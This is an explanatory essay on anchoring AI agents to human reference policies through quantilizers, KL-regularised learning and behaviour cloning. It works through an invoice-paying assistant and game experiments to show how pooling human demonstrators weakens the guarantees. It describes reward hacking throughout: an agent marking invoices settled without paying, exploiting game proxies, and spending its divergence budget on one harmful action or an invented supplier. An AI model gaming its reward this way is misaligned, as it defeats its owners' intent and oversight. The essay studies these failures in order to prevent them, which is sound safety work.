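# Whose behaviour should define the safe reference policy for an AI agent

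## What a reference policy is and why it matters whose behaviour it copies

A reference policy is a model of how trusted people would act, which the designers of an AI agent use to keep the agent's behaviour within familiar bounds. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent may pursue its goal only through actions that the reference policy makes likely enough. An agent limited in this way is called an *anchored agent*. Theorists have worked out several forms of this limit and what each one guarantees. Every guarantee is relative to the reference policy, so it is only as good as the behaviour of the people that policy models.

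### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose an AI office assistant handles payments to suppliers. Its owners want it to pay the right people the right amounts on time. That is hard to express as a number, so they reward it for each invoice that the accounts system shows as settled, with a bonus for speed. This score is a *proxy reward*, a measurable approximation of what the owners want. The difference usually matters little, but the quickest way to get an invoice shown as settled is to mark it as settled without sending any money. An agent that maximises the proxy reward and is capable enough to find this trick will use it on every invoice.

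Real systems have done similar things, mostly in games and simulations. Carey (2019) lists several examples in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. A program learning the boat-racing game Coastrunners got its best score by circling endlessly to hit one boost, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved under a reward for speed grew long legs and fell over. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that extremely high reward is itself a bad sign. They cite earlier theoretical work on worlds with limited resources, where pushing a few measured features to the extreme can do arbitrarily large damage to features nobody measured.

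Any list the owners wrote of what the assistant must not do would be incomplete, but their human clerks already avoid most of those actions without a list. A clerk who gets an invoice with unfamiliar bank details phones the supplier, because a change of bank details is a common sign of fraud. The clerk's past decisions reflect that knowledge, which the proxy reward leaves out. So the designers train a model on the clerks' records to predict what a clerk did in each situation. This is *behaviour cloning*, and the clerks are the *demonstrators*, the people (or sometimes other models) whose recorded actions the reference policy learns to copy.

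A good clone would do the job about as well as the clerks, mistakes included. The owners want something better, at least on the parts of the job that the proxy reward measures properly. Anchoring is a compromise in which the agent raises the proxy reward while keeping its behaviour close to the clerks'.

### Choosing from the top of what people do

Suppose an invoice arrives with bank details that differ from those on file. In 70% of such cases, the clerks phone the supplier before paying. They pass the invoice to a manager in 25%, pay the old account at once in 4%, and pay the new account at once in 1%. They never mark the invoice as settled without sending money.

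Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simple way to use such a distribution. MIRI's *New paper* summarises her method, the *quantilizer*, which has one setting, a fraction q. It ranks the actions by proxy reward and keeps the best ones until their reference probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often the reference policy takes each. With q = 1, the agent simply imitates the reference policy. As q approaches zero, it takes the highest-scoring action that the reference policy ever takes.

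Fast actions score best here. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the highest-scoring 10% of the clerks' behaviour, which consists of both kinds of immediate payment (5%) and phone calls (5%). It therefore pays the new account 10% of the time, pays the old account 40% of the time and phones first 50% of the time.

The guarantee follows from one observation. Write p(a) for the reference probability of an action and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. The kept actions have a total reference probability of q, and their probabilities must now sum to one, so each of them grows by a factor of 1/q. An action on the borderline may grow by less, and the discarded actions drop to zero. Hence, for every action,

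$$Q(a) \le \frac{p(a)}{q}.$$

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the harm that the proxy reward leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[c].$$

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the reference policy. Suppose that paying an unverified new account loses £10,000 on average and that the clerks' other actions have no hidden cost. If the clerks lose an average of £100 per such invoice, the 0.1-quantilizer loses £1,000, ten times as much. A 0.01-quantilizer pays the new account every time and loses £10,000. These losses reach the bound because all of the harm comes from the clerks' highest-scoring action. That is the worst case, but it is also a fairly natural one when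 the proxy is badly chosen.

The result is attractive because the designers don't need to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the reference policy to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely fine, even if nobody has inspected the apples. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best of the strategies that limit harm in this way.

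However, this guarantee depends on the assumption that costs are never negative. Suppose that passing an invoice to a manager has a hidden benefit of £400, because managers sometimes uncover a wider fraud. The clerks' average hidden cost is now £100 minus a quarter of £400, which is zero. The guarantee would limit the 0.1-quantilizer's average hidden cost to ten times that, which is also zero. But the quantilizer still loses £1,000 per invoice, because it keeps the clerks' harmful habit and never passes anything to a manager, which had offset the harm. Carey extended the guarantee, in a weaker form, to hidden benefits with a known ceiling. If neither benefits nor costs have a ceiling, no bound holds for any quantilizer short of pure imitation.

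The factor of 1/q applies to a single decision, and it can compound when decisions are repeated. Over a hundred invoices whose losses add up, the factor stays at ten. But some harms depend on a whole *trajectory*, a sequence of situations and actions from the start of a task to its end. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes three decisions in a row, a given sequence of three actions can become a thousand times as likely as it was among the clerks. MIRI notes that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

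### Charging for each departure

The quantilizer remains mostly an object of theory; a short entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The common practical method is KL-regularised reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to raise a reward, and the regularised version subtracts a charge for departing from the reference policy:

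$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}.$$

Here π is the agent's policy, r is the proxy reward and β is a weight that the designers choose. The *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, in units called nats, and is zero when the two are identical. Cohen and colleagues interpret it in terms of an observer who sees the actions but doesn't know whether the agent or the reference policy produced them. If the agent did, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence for this that the observer can expect to gain.

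To get the policy that maximises J, we multiply each reference probability by $e^{r(a)/\beta}$ and rescale the results so that they sum to one. With made-up rewards for the five actions, the invoice example gives the following result.

| Action | Proxy reward | Clerks | 0.1-quantilizer | KL agent, β = 1 | KL agent, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark as settled, send nothing | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
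| Pay the new account at once | 4 | 1% | 10% | 16% | 58% |
| Pay the old account at once | 3 | 4% | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| Phone the supplier, then pay | 1 | 70% | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| Pass to a manager | 0 | 25% | 0 | 7% | 0.5% |

The top row stays at zero whatever its reward, because zero times anything is zero. The *support* of a policy is the set of actions to which it gives more than zero probability. If a policy gives any probability to an action outside the reference policy's support, its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. Formal results take this into account. For example, *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives an exact formula for how far a policy falls short of the best regularised one, but only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is finite.

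Inside the support, the penalty discourages unlikely actions but doesn't rule them out. An agent that always takes an action with a 1% reference probability incurs a penalty of ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. For a one-in-a-million action, the penalty is about 13.8 nats, so an action that is ten thousand times rarer incurs only three times the penalty. The deterrent effect also depends on the scale of the reward. The quantilizer's cap of 1/q holds however large the reward is, whereas halving β in the table (or doubling every reward) raises the dangerous payment from 16% to 58%.

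Some designers set a *KL budget* instead, which limits the agent's total divergence from the reference policy. Divergence adds up over the steps of a trajectory, so an agent could act exactly like a clerk for months and then use the whole budget on one invoice.

The distance between policies could also be measured by subtracting their probabilities, but raising an action's probability from 0 to 1% would then barely register, which is why Cohen and colleagues prefer the KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence is stricter, because when the agent is certain to take an action, the penalty grows in proportion to how rare that action is under the reference policy. In the experiments in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which used environments known to be prone to reward hacking, chi-squared regularisation often achieved a higher true reward than KL regularisation.

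The zero at the top of the table describes the clerks, but the agent stays close to a model of the clerks. Even after ten thousand records in which nobody faked a settlement, a sensible learner can't rule out that somebody might. If the model gives the trick a probability of one in ten thousand, the agent with β = 0.5 will use it about 4% of the time. Cohen and colleagues show that the agent's divergence from the people can in principle be infinite, even though behaviour cloning fits the model's predictions to what the people did and the KL charge keeps the agent near the model. A single action that the people never take is enough, if the model gives it a small probability.

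### Which people

The quantilizer's guarantee limits its expected hidden cost to a multiple of the reference policy's, but the proof doesn't limit the reference policy's own cost. Demski and Garrabrant set q by dividing the reference policy's average harm by the expected harm considered acceptable. If clerks lose an average of £100 per suspicious invoice and the owners could accept an expected loss of £500, q would be 0.2. Demski and Garrabrant then ask where "trusted" distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate the average harm. For rare disasters that estimate is close to guesswork, since ten thousand records will probably contain no trace of an error that clerks make once in a million decisions.

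The literature's suggestions about whom to trust are brief and differ from one another. MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper suggests weighting actions by how likely "a human" is to perform them. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) discusses the related target of having an AI system do what a trusted human would have done with some time to think. Cohen and colleagues mention "randomly sampled humans", and sensibly add that these people need only be trustworthy about the particular bad outcomes at issue.

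These would be quite different reference policies for the payments assistant. An experienced clerk with time to think phones the supplier. A randomly sampled adult may never have processed an invoice and might well pay whichever account is printed on it. A clerk whom the owners trust to spot fraud may be bad at tax.

The demonstrators' skill affects safety as well as usefulness. Taylor and colleagues say the main problem with quantilizers is that a random draw from the reference distribution must be safe, and a random draw from its top 1% must also be likely to solve the task. If the demonstrators handle a task well one time in five, the designers can set q at around 0.2 and accept at most five times the demonstrators' hidden cost. If they do so only once in a thousand attempts, q has to be about 0.001, and the limit rises to a thousand times that cost. Clumsy demonstrators who never do anything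 terrible could therefore make a worse reference policy than experts with a slightly higher rate of serious errors.

Most reference policies come from more than one person, and the usual way to combine people is to put all their records in one dataset and clone it. This has a definite mathematical meaning. The policy that best predicts a mixed dataset is a *linear pool*, a weighted average of the demonstrators' probabilities:

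$$p(a \mid s) = \sum_i w_i(s)\,p_i(a \mid s),$$

where s is the situation, $p_i$ is the policy of demonstrator i and $w_i(s)$ is that person's share of the records in that situation. Fitting a model to demonstrations in this way also teaches it the different styles of behaviour they contain, as *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out. Whatever any one demonstrator does, the linear pool permits to some degree.

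So the clerks' 1% could mean several things. Each of ten clerks might pay an unverified account once in a hundred suspicious invoices, or nine might never do so and the tenth might do so 10% of the time. The pooled probabilities are the same in both cases, so a quantilizer built on them would behave the same way, but owners who knew the facts would respond differently. If only one clerk were careless, they would first ask whether that person belongs among the demonstrators.

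The weights in a pooled dataset may also need checking, because they usually come about by accident. A clerk who skips phone calls gets through more invoices and so leaves more records. If the careless clerk had produced half of the records for this situation, the pool's probability of paying the new account at once would rise from 1% to 5%, even though none of the ten clerks had changed their behaviour. The 0.1-quantilizer would then pay it at once half the time.

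How to combine the demonstrators' behaviour is a separate choice. Averaging is the default, but a geometric pool multiplies their probabilities and rescales the result, which rules out any action that at least one of them never takes. Under this rule, the assistant would never pay an unverified account if even one clerk never did.

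## Agents built on human game players, and the effect of one careless player

Quantilizers have been built at least once from recordings of real people, unlike the ten invented clerks in the invoice example. In 2019 Carey altered three computer games so that the reward the agents received differed from the intended one. He then gathered recordings of people playing the games and trained quantilizers on them. One person played the first game, two played the second, and an online crowd open to anyone played the third.

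### Three altered games

In Mountain Car, a car starts in a valley between two hills and has to reach a finish line on the right. The true reward is minus one point per time step, so arriving sooner gives a higher score. The proxy reward at each step is how far to the right the car is. Crossing the line ends the episode and stops the proxy reward, so an agent that maximises the proxy stays on the right-hand hill and never finishes.

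Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. Its true reward is one point for every time step plus the distance it moves forward, and the proxy is its average forward lean at the ankle. Leaning was correlated with good hopping in the human runs, but the agent trained on lean alone fell forward.

In Video Pinball, the proxy is the ordinary game score. A player can nudge the table to keep the ball bouncing between the two upper-right bumpers, which scores points. Carey assumed that the designer dislikes this trick, and so defined the true reward as the score minus a penalty for the share of time the ball spends between those bumpers.

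The experimenter played all 901 runs of Mountain Car. Carey lists 3,835 runs of Hopper by the author and a student volunteer, though the stated split of 1,462 and 2,273 adds up to 3,735. They took about four hours in total, or less than four seconds per run, so the hopper probably fell over soon after setting off in most runs. The 380 runs of Video Pinball came from *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset*, a public collection by Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues (2017).

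Carey built each quantilizer by ranking the human runs by proxy reward, keeping the top fraction q, and training a neural network to clone them. This method selects whole episodes, so in theory the cap of 1/q applies once per episode and doesn't compound from step to step. The methods description gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the plotted results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. Carey compared the quantilizers with an imitator that cloned every run and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

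In all three games the optimiser earned a high proxy reward and a low true one, and the quantilizers beat it. The Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did clearly better than plain imitation, but those with larger q hardly improved on it, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too generous. The experiments are decent evidence that staying close to human behaviour avoids the worst ways of gaming the proxy reward, but weak evidence that copying the highest-scoring runs is better than copying all of them.

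The smallest quantilizers are also based on very few runs. The top 1% is about 38 runs in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, and one player could have produced all four of the Video Pinball runs.

### Why the guarantee didn't help in Video Pinball

Video Pinball should have been the best case because it is the only one of the three games where Taylor's guarantee applies. Its bumper penalty can only lower the score, so the hidden cost is never negative. Carey points to two gaps between theory and practice. The network learns from a sample of human play rather than the underlying distribution, and it copies that sample imperfectly.

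Two other experiments suggest that the copying was very imperfect in this game. Kurin and colleagues collected their data through a website where anyone could play in a browser, with progress bars comparing each player with the best human and with an AI system. In the first release, the players' Video Pinball scores ranged from 100 to 67,150. The researchers trained separate agents on all the runs and on the top 50%, 25% and 5% by score. This is close to quantilizing, except that the score was also the true goal and the training used the rewards as well as the players' actions. The agents averaged 8,823, 11,216, 24,351 and 17,775 points respectively, while an agent pressing buttons at random averaged 30,368.

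Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, used ordinary behaviour cloning on 380 Video Pinball episodes from the same collection. Their best agent, trained on the top 5% of episodes, scored 21,715, while random play scored 22,622. An agent that can't outscore random play has not learned the players' habits, good or bad, so we can infer little about it from a guarantee about agents that sample from those habits.

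Selecting the best runs helped in some other games. In Q\*bert, Kanervisto and colleagues' agent improved from barely above random play to more than 20% of the human benchmark when they kept only the top 5% of episodes. In Space Invaders, an agent trained on the two best episodes did as well as one trained on all 905 (193 points against 190). A small amount of good play can therefore be enough to learn from. This is encouraging for usefulness but less so for safety, because so few episodes may well come from only one or two people.

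Nobody seems to have followed Carey with another experiment that trains a quantilizer on recorded human play and measures a hidden cost. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the same method under the name "percentile behavior cloning", which means cloning only the best x% of runs by return. Its purpose there is to get a better score out of mediocre data, and the score is assumed to measure what the designer wants.

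Other experiments also separate the reward an agent sees from its true reward, but don't use recorded human behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), simulated agents moved around a grid with up to four good tiles, worth 0.9 each, and one corrupt tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. The quantilizing agent's displayed reward was similar to an ordinary learning agent's, and its true reward was much higher, though more variable. The traffic experiment in *Correlated Proxies* anchored its agent to a standard model of human driving rather than to recorded drivers. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* is more similar to the experiments with human players, because its agent chooses from a codebook of short action sequences distilled from human demonstrations. The codebook limits what the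 agent can do, but not how often it uses the rarer sequences.

### A condition on the average player

Carey's theorems show what the designers have to assume about their demonstrators. Write U(a) for the proxy reward of an action (here, a whole episode) and I(a) for the hidden reward, so that the true reward is U(a) + I(a). The hidden reward is the hidden cost of the invoice example with its sign reversed. If D is the distribution of the demonstrators' behaviour, Carey calls the demonstration *k-adequate* when

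$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[I(a)] \ge -k.$$

The demonstrators lose at most k on average through things that the proxy leaves out. The reasoning is that a teacher may forget to mention something in the instructions but must then get it right in the demonstration.

When D is a linear pool of several people, the left-hand side is a weighted average of their individual results:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_i}[I(a)] \ge -k.$$

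No individual player has to be adequate for the pool to pass. If 99 of 100 equally weighted players lose nothing, the last can lose 100k per episode and the pool still passes. The last player can lose even more if the other 99 produce hidden benefits.

What follows from k-adequacy depends on how far the hidden reward can go in each direction. Suppose first that it has a ceiling b, so hidden benefits are limited while harms may be of any size. The quantilizer Q then satisfies

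$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[U+I] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,b.$$

With b = 0, this is Taylor's original result. The last term accounts for the loss from discarding beneficial episodes, as the invoice quantilizer did with referrals to managers. At q = 0.01, this term is 99b. Taylor's proof that no other strategy gives a better guarantee also applies to this case.

Suppose instead that no action can lose more than some amount L, while benefits are unlimited. The optimiser then gets at least the maximum of U minus L, and the imitator gets at least the demonstrators' average proxy reward minus k. No strategy can guarantee more than the larger of these two amounts, so a quantilizer has no advantage.

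If there is no limit on how harmful or beneficial an action can be, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. If the first action is enormously harmful and the second has a matching benefit, the demonstrators' average result remains acceptable while the agent's can be arbitrarily bad. Carey treats Mountain Car and Hopper as cases of this kind, so the one clear success over imitation, in Hopper, came without a guarantee.

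### One careless player in a hundred

Suppose 100 players contribute equally to a pool. Ninety-nine of them cause some serious harm in one episode out of 10,000, and one causes it in one episode out of 10. The pool's harm rate is

$$\frac{99 \times 0.0001 + 0.1}{100} \approx 0.0011.$$

One person causes 91% of the harm, although this figure looks good on its own. A 0.01-quantilizer multiplies the pool's rate by at most 100, which gives a bound of 0.11.

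This bound is nearly exact if the careless player's episodes have the highest proxy rewards. Those episodes make up exactly 1% of the pool, so the quantilizer keeps all of them and no others. It then behaves like the careless player, with a harm rate of 0.1. The careless player could plausibly score highest, because people who skip precautions tend to be fast, and a proxy that leaves out the precautions will reward their speed.

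Without the careless player, the pool's harm rate is 0.0001 and the bound on the quantilizer's harm rate at q = 0.01 is 0.01, a tenth of what that player alone produces. If harm were unrelated to the score, the quantilizer's actual harm rate would be 0.0001.

| q | Bound with the careless player | Harm rate if that player's episodes score highest | Bound without that player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
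| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | none | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The third column assumes that the careless player's harmful episodes score no better than that player's harmless ones. If they do score better, a 0.001-quantilizer can be much worse than the careless player. That player's harmful episodes make up 0.1% of the pool, exactly enough to fill the quantilizer's selection, in which case it would cause harm every time.

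Plain imitation is much less sensitive to the careless player, who raises the imitator's harm rate from 0.0001 to 0.0011, which may be tolerable. The effect of one bad demonstrator therefore depends heavily on how hard the agent selects, so quantilizing can be dangerous even with a pool that is safe to copy.

### The price of copying one person

The same thing happens with a KL budget. Suppose the pool works by drawing one person at the start of each episode, with probability $w_i$, who then plays to the end. Let $P_i(\tau)$ be the probability that person i produces the trajectory τ. The pool's probability of τ is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which belongs to person j, so

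$$P(\tau) = \sum_i w_i P_i(\tau) \;\ge\; w_j P_j(\tau).$$

The ratio of $P_j(\tau)$ to $P(\tau)$ is thus never more than $1/w_j$, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_j\,\|\,P) = \sum_\tau P_j(\tau)\ln\frac{P_j(\tau)}{P(\tau)} \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w_j}.$$

A demonstrator with weight w in the pool lies within ln(1/w) nats of the pool. For one person in 100, that is ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. An agent allowed to diverge that far from the pool can copy that person for a whole episode, however long it is.

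As an episode gets longer, the total penalty levels off, because each careless action is further evidence that the careless player is the one playing. Suppose the careless player always takes a certain shortcut when it comes up, and the other 99 take it half the time. At the first opportunity, the pool's probability of the shortcut is 50.5%, so the penalty for taking it is 0.68 nats. Taking it slightly raises the pool's probability of the next shortcut, which makes the next penalty slightly smaller. After ten shortcuts in a row, the total penalty is 4.5 nats, and the pool gives a probability of about 91% that the careless player is playing. The rest of the episode adds less than 0.1 nats, regardless of its length.

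This holds for a reference policy that takes account of the episode so far. A clone that receives only the current screen, like those of Kanervisto and colleagues, blends the players again at every step. Each shortcut would then use 0.68 nats of the budget, which would run out at the seventh shortcut, though blending at every step also has risks.

Adding people to the pool makes it safer, but slowly. An agent needs 6.9 nats to copy one person in 1,000 and 9.2 nats to copy one in 10,000. Cohen and colleagues gave an agent built on a language model two budgets, and the smaller, 10 nats, would be enough to copy one person in about 22,000.

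Cohen and colleagues' main theorem uses the same inequality, but the members of their mixture are hypotheses about how a demonstrator behaves. A cautious learner gives some weight to the hypothesis that the demonstrator will switch to pursuing maximum reward after some event that has never happened before. Once that event occurs, an agent can behave as this hypothesis predicts for a limited and often small penalty, even if no careless player exists.

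A KL budget is also looser than a quantilizer's cap of the same nominal size, because it limits only an average of log-ratios, while the cap applies to every episode separately. A 0.01-quantilizer makes no episode more than 100 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so its KL divergence never exceeds 4.6 nats and its harm rate in the example can't exceed 0.11. An agent limited only by a KL budget of 4.6 nats can use the whole budget to make harmful episodes more likely. If those episodes score highest, it can produce them about 76% of the time.

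The same difference appears if 900 careful players are added, which reduces the careless player's weight to 0.001. The bound for a 0.01-quantilizer falls from 0.11 to 0.02. But an agent allowed 4.6 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy can still copy the careless player in about three quarters of its episodes if that player's episodes are unlike anyone else's.

A stricter divergence helps more. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take up a worst-case problem much like Carey's. In place of k-adequacy they assume that the true reward has a correlation r with the proxy across the reference policy's behaviour. Their agent then maximises the improvement over the reference policy that it can count on whichever such reward is the true one. Measured in standard deviations of the true reward, this guaranteed improvement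 is

$$r\,x - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - x^2},$$

where x is how far the agent's average proxy reward lies above the reference policy's, in standard deviations, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the situations and actions that the two policies produce.

For an agent that copies one person in 100, χ² can be as high as 99. With r = 0.7, the expression is then positive only if that person's average proxy reward is at least 7.1 standard deviations above the pool's. A careless player who scores very well but below that threshold would not be worth copying. In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues' agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained by the method of *Correlated Proxies*.

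However, the correlation is a property of the whole pool, as k-adequacy is. One player in 100 for whom the proxy and the true reward diverge may hardly change r, unless the harm is large enough to dominate the calculation. *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as getting a lower true reward than the base policy. This definition has a related weakness, because the more careless the people behind the base policy are, the worse an agent can behave before it counts as reward hacking.

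### Removing, capping and down-weighting

The obvious remedy is to remove the careless player, which would be quite easy in the example. If a reviewer can recognise the harm on sight, a sample of 44 of that player's episodes has a 99% chance of including a harmful one. For a player who causes harm once in 100 episodes, the reviewer would need about 460 episodes for the same chance.

The records must show who played and make the harm visible. Reviewers may miss hidden harm that the score also leaves out. Scores don't identify players either. Kurin and colleagues sorted episodes into groups from "novice" to "expert" by final score, so a strong player's bad game would count as a novice's.

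Reviewing only the episodes that the quantilizer keeps would take less work. A person could watch all 38 episodes in Hopper's top 1% in a few minutes. It would also help to count how many players these episodes come from, because if they all come from one player, the designers are trusting that person and hardly using the other 99 players' behaviour.

Capping each person's share of the data prevents one prolific player from dominating the pool by accident. In the stated split for Hopper, the student volunteer produced 61% of the runs and Carey produced 39%. An agent would have needed only 0.5 nats to copy the volunteer exactly and 0.9 nats to copy Carey.

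In the careless-player example, the players' shares of the pool were already equal, but the quantilizer still ended up imitating one player. To prevent that, a cap on each player's share has to apply after the episodes are ranked. For example, the designers could take the top 1% of each player's episodes instead of the top 1% of the pool. The careless player would then supply only 1% of the selection. If all of those episodes were harmful and the other 99 players had a harm rate of at most 0.01 each, the bound for the whole selection would be about 0.02, down from 0.11. The proxy reward would be lower, because the selection would include the best efforts of some weak players.

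Reducing a careless player's weight in the reference policy works better for quantilizers than for agents with a KL budget. Cutting the weight by a factor of ten cuts the player's contribution to the quantilizer's bound by the same factor, but adds only 2.3 nats to the KL divergence needed to copy the player. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent could still copy a player whose weight is one in 10,000, because doing so takes at most about 9.2 nats.

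Choosing the weights is also a problem. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) pooled the data of all its human participants and compared several ways of learning from them. One weighted method estimates how expert each recorded action is, and another copies people where they behave consistently and ignores them where their actions vary a lot. *Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) ranks demonstrations of physical tasks by how smooth the movements are. One version of its filter improved performance on real manipulation tasks by 20% with half the data. Measuring smoothness is useful for safety because it doesn't depend on the proxy reward, so a flaw in the proxy won't also distort the choice of demonstrators. But the filter would still accept a careless player whose movements are smooth.

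All of these remedies are open to the objection that the outlier may be the most able player. Carey's only clear gain over imitation came from the top 1% of Hopper runs, and results on Q\*bert improved when the agent learned from the top 5%. A rule that removes unusual players could easily remove the skilled play that lets a quantilizer outperform imitation. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* goes further and argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it draws on to exactly the extent that it is more powerful.

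That seems too pessimistic. Suppose the top scorer in the example is one of the 99 careful players. The 0.01-quantilizer then plays as that person does, with a harm rate of 0.0001, compared with 0.0011 for the pool. It is both better at the game and safer than the pool. But the designers can't tell from the scores whether the top scorer is careful or careless, so they need other evidence about that player.

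Players who score equally well can still produce agents that perform very differently. Kanervisto and colleagues recorded three people playing two scenarios of the shooting game Doom. In the simpler one, collecting medical kits in a maze, all three got the highest possible score in every recorded game. Yet agents trained on one person's data averaged between 4 and 11 points, depending on the person, and the best of them slightly outscored an agent trained on all three. In the other scenario, a fight against varied enemies with many weapons available, the agent trained on all three players beat every agent trained on one. The researchers attributed this to the fight's greater complexity, which makes more data useful. Dropping a player is therefore likely to hurt the agent more in a varied task, because that player may have been the only one to show it what to do in some situations.

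## When a pool of people does what none of them would do

*Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) compared people who steered a simulated robot arm to pick up a round nut and put it on a peg. One operator lowered the arm and then moved it across to the nut, while another moved it across and then down. Both routes work, and people seem to pick one without thinking about it. A policy trained to imitate 30 demonstrations from the first operator succeeded in 13.3% of attempts. Adding ten more from the same operator raised the success rate to 26.7%, but adding ten from the second operator instead lowered it to 7.3%.

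That drop is only about nine successes in 150 attempts. The drop was much larger when the robot had to put a hammer in a drawer, and five demonstrations from the least compatible operator cut the success rate from 24.7% to 4.0%.

The problem here comes from how a learner combines people's behaviour, not from a careless individual like the outlier among the 100 game players. The learner can average two actions into a third that nobody took, switch from imitating one person to another midway, or join two harmless habits into a harmful sequence. Averaging and switching mostly make a robot clumsy, but joining habits can produce an agent that competently does something harmful.

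### Averaging and switching

In *IIFL*, Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023) simulated a robot facing an obstacle that it could pass on either side. A scripted supervisor gave 100 demonstrations, choosing a side at random each time. An ordinary clone of the supervisor failed in all 100 trials because it couldn't get past the fork. It outputs a single action, and training minimises the squared distance between that action and the recorded ones. If "up" is +1 and "down" is −1, the best output is their mean, zero.

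This failure comes from the learner, not the linear pool, which averages probabilities and so gives half to each side and nothing to the middle. Datta and colleagues also used a model that can represent several good actions at once, and it got past the fork. They then had two people supervise four real robot arms pushing cubes around obstacles. When the two routes were equally long, one person went clockwise and the other counterclockwise. The ordinary clone averaged 2.0 successes per trial, and the clone that could represent both routes averaged 20.3.

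Averaging is a more serious problem when the clone is the reference policy. If the clone's distribution over actions is a bell curve centred on the mean, steering straight into the obstacle becomes the most probable action, and a KL penalty pulls the agent towards it. A geometric pool has the same problem, because the product of two equally wide bell curves is another bell curve centred halfway between them.

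Switching happens when a policy has no memory and in effect picks a new operator to copy many times a second. In the nut task, the policy would move down a little, then across a little, and end up on a diagonal where it has no examples from either operator. Gandhi and colleagues describe a related problem where the retrained policy follows the original operator for most of an attempt but the new one in a few situations, often with catastrophic results.

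A common remedy is action chunking, in which the policy commits to a sequence of actions before taking a new observation. *Bidirectional Decoding* (2024) also chooses each new chunk to fit the strategy of the previous one. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues found that chunking helps for reasons other than preventing switching. They tested policies that choose every action separately, using an observation from several steps earlier. Across 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, these policies did as well as chunking or better. Switching is therefore probably not the main problem on standard robot benchmarks, though it could still matter when demonstrators differ as sharply as the two nut operators.

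### Two clerks and one supplier

Suppose clerk A adds new suppliers to the payments system and never pays anyone, while clerk B pays listed suppliers and never adds any. Many firms separate these jobs because someone who can do both can invent a supplier and pay it. A request to add a supplier arrives, followed by an invoice from that supplier. Clerk A would add the supplier but not pay the invoice. Clerk B would ignore the request and pay the invoice only if the supplier were already listed.

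The designers give the clerks equal weight. They can mix them afresh at each step, or draw one clerk at the start of the episode and follow that clerk to the end. Leaving out the probabilities of outside events, which are the same either way, a trajectory τ has probability

$$P_{\text{step}}(\tau)=\prod_t\sum_i w_i\,p_i(a_t\mid s_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad P_{\text{episode}}(\tau)=\sum_i w_i\prod_t p_i(a_t\mid s_t).$$

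With a fresh draw at each step, the policy adds the supplier with probability 1/2 and then pays with probability 1/2, so it does both in a quarter of episodes. With one draw per episode, the probability is

$$\tfrac12(1\times 0)+\tfrac12(0\times 1)=0.$$

An agent that always adds and pays the supplier therefore diverges from the step-by-step mixture by ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A budget of 10 nats would let the agent do this with seven invented suppliers. Its divergence from the per-episode mixture is infinite.

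The quantilizer's guarantee doesn't prevent this. If adding and paying at once earns the highest proxy reward, a quantilizer that selects whole episodes with q = 0.25 does it every time. Its hidden cost is then four times that of the reference policy, which is the most the bound allows. The reference policy already did this in a quarter of episodes, although neither clerk ever did. The earlier rule that a pool's average harm is the weighted average of its members' harms holds only for a policy that draws one person per episode. With step-by-step mixing, the designers could check each clerk's work thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a dangerous reference policy.

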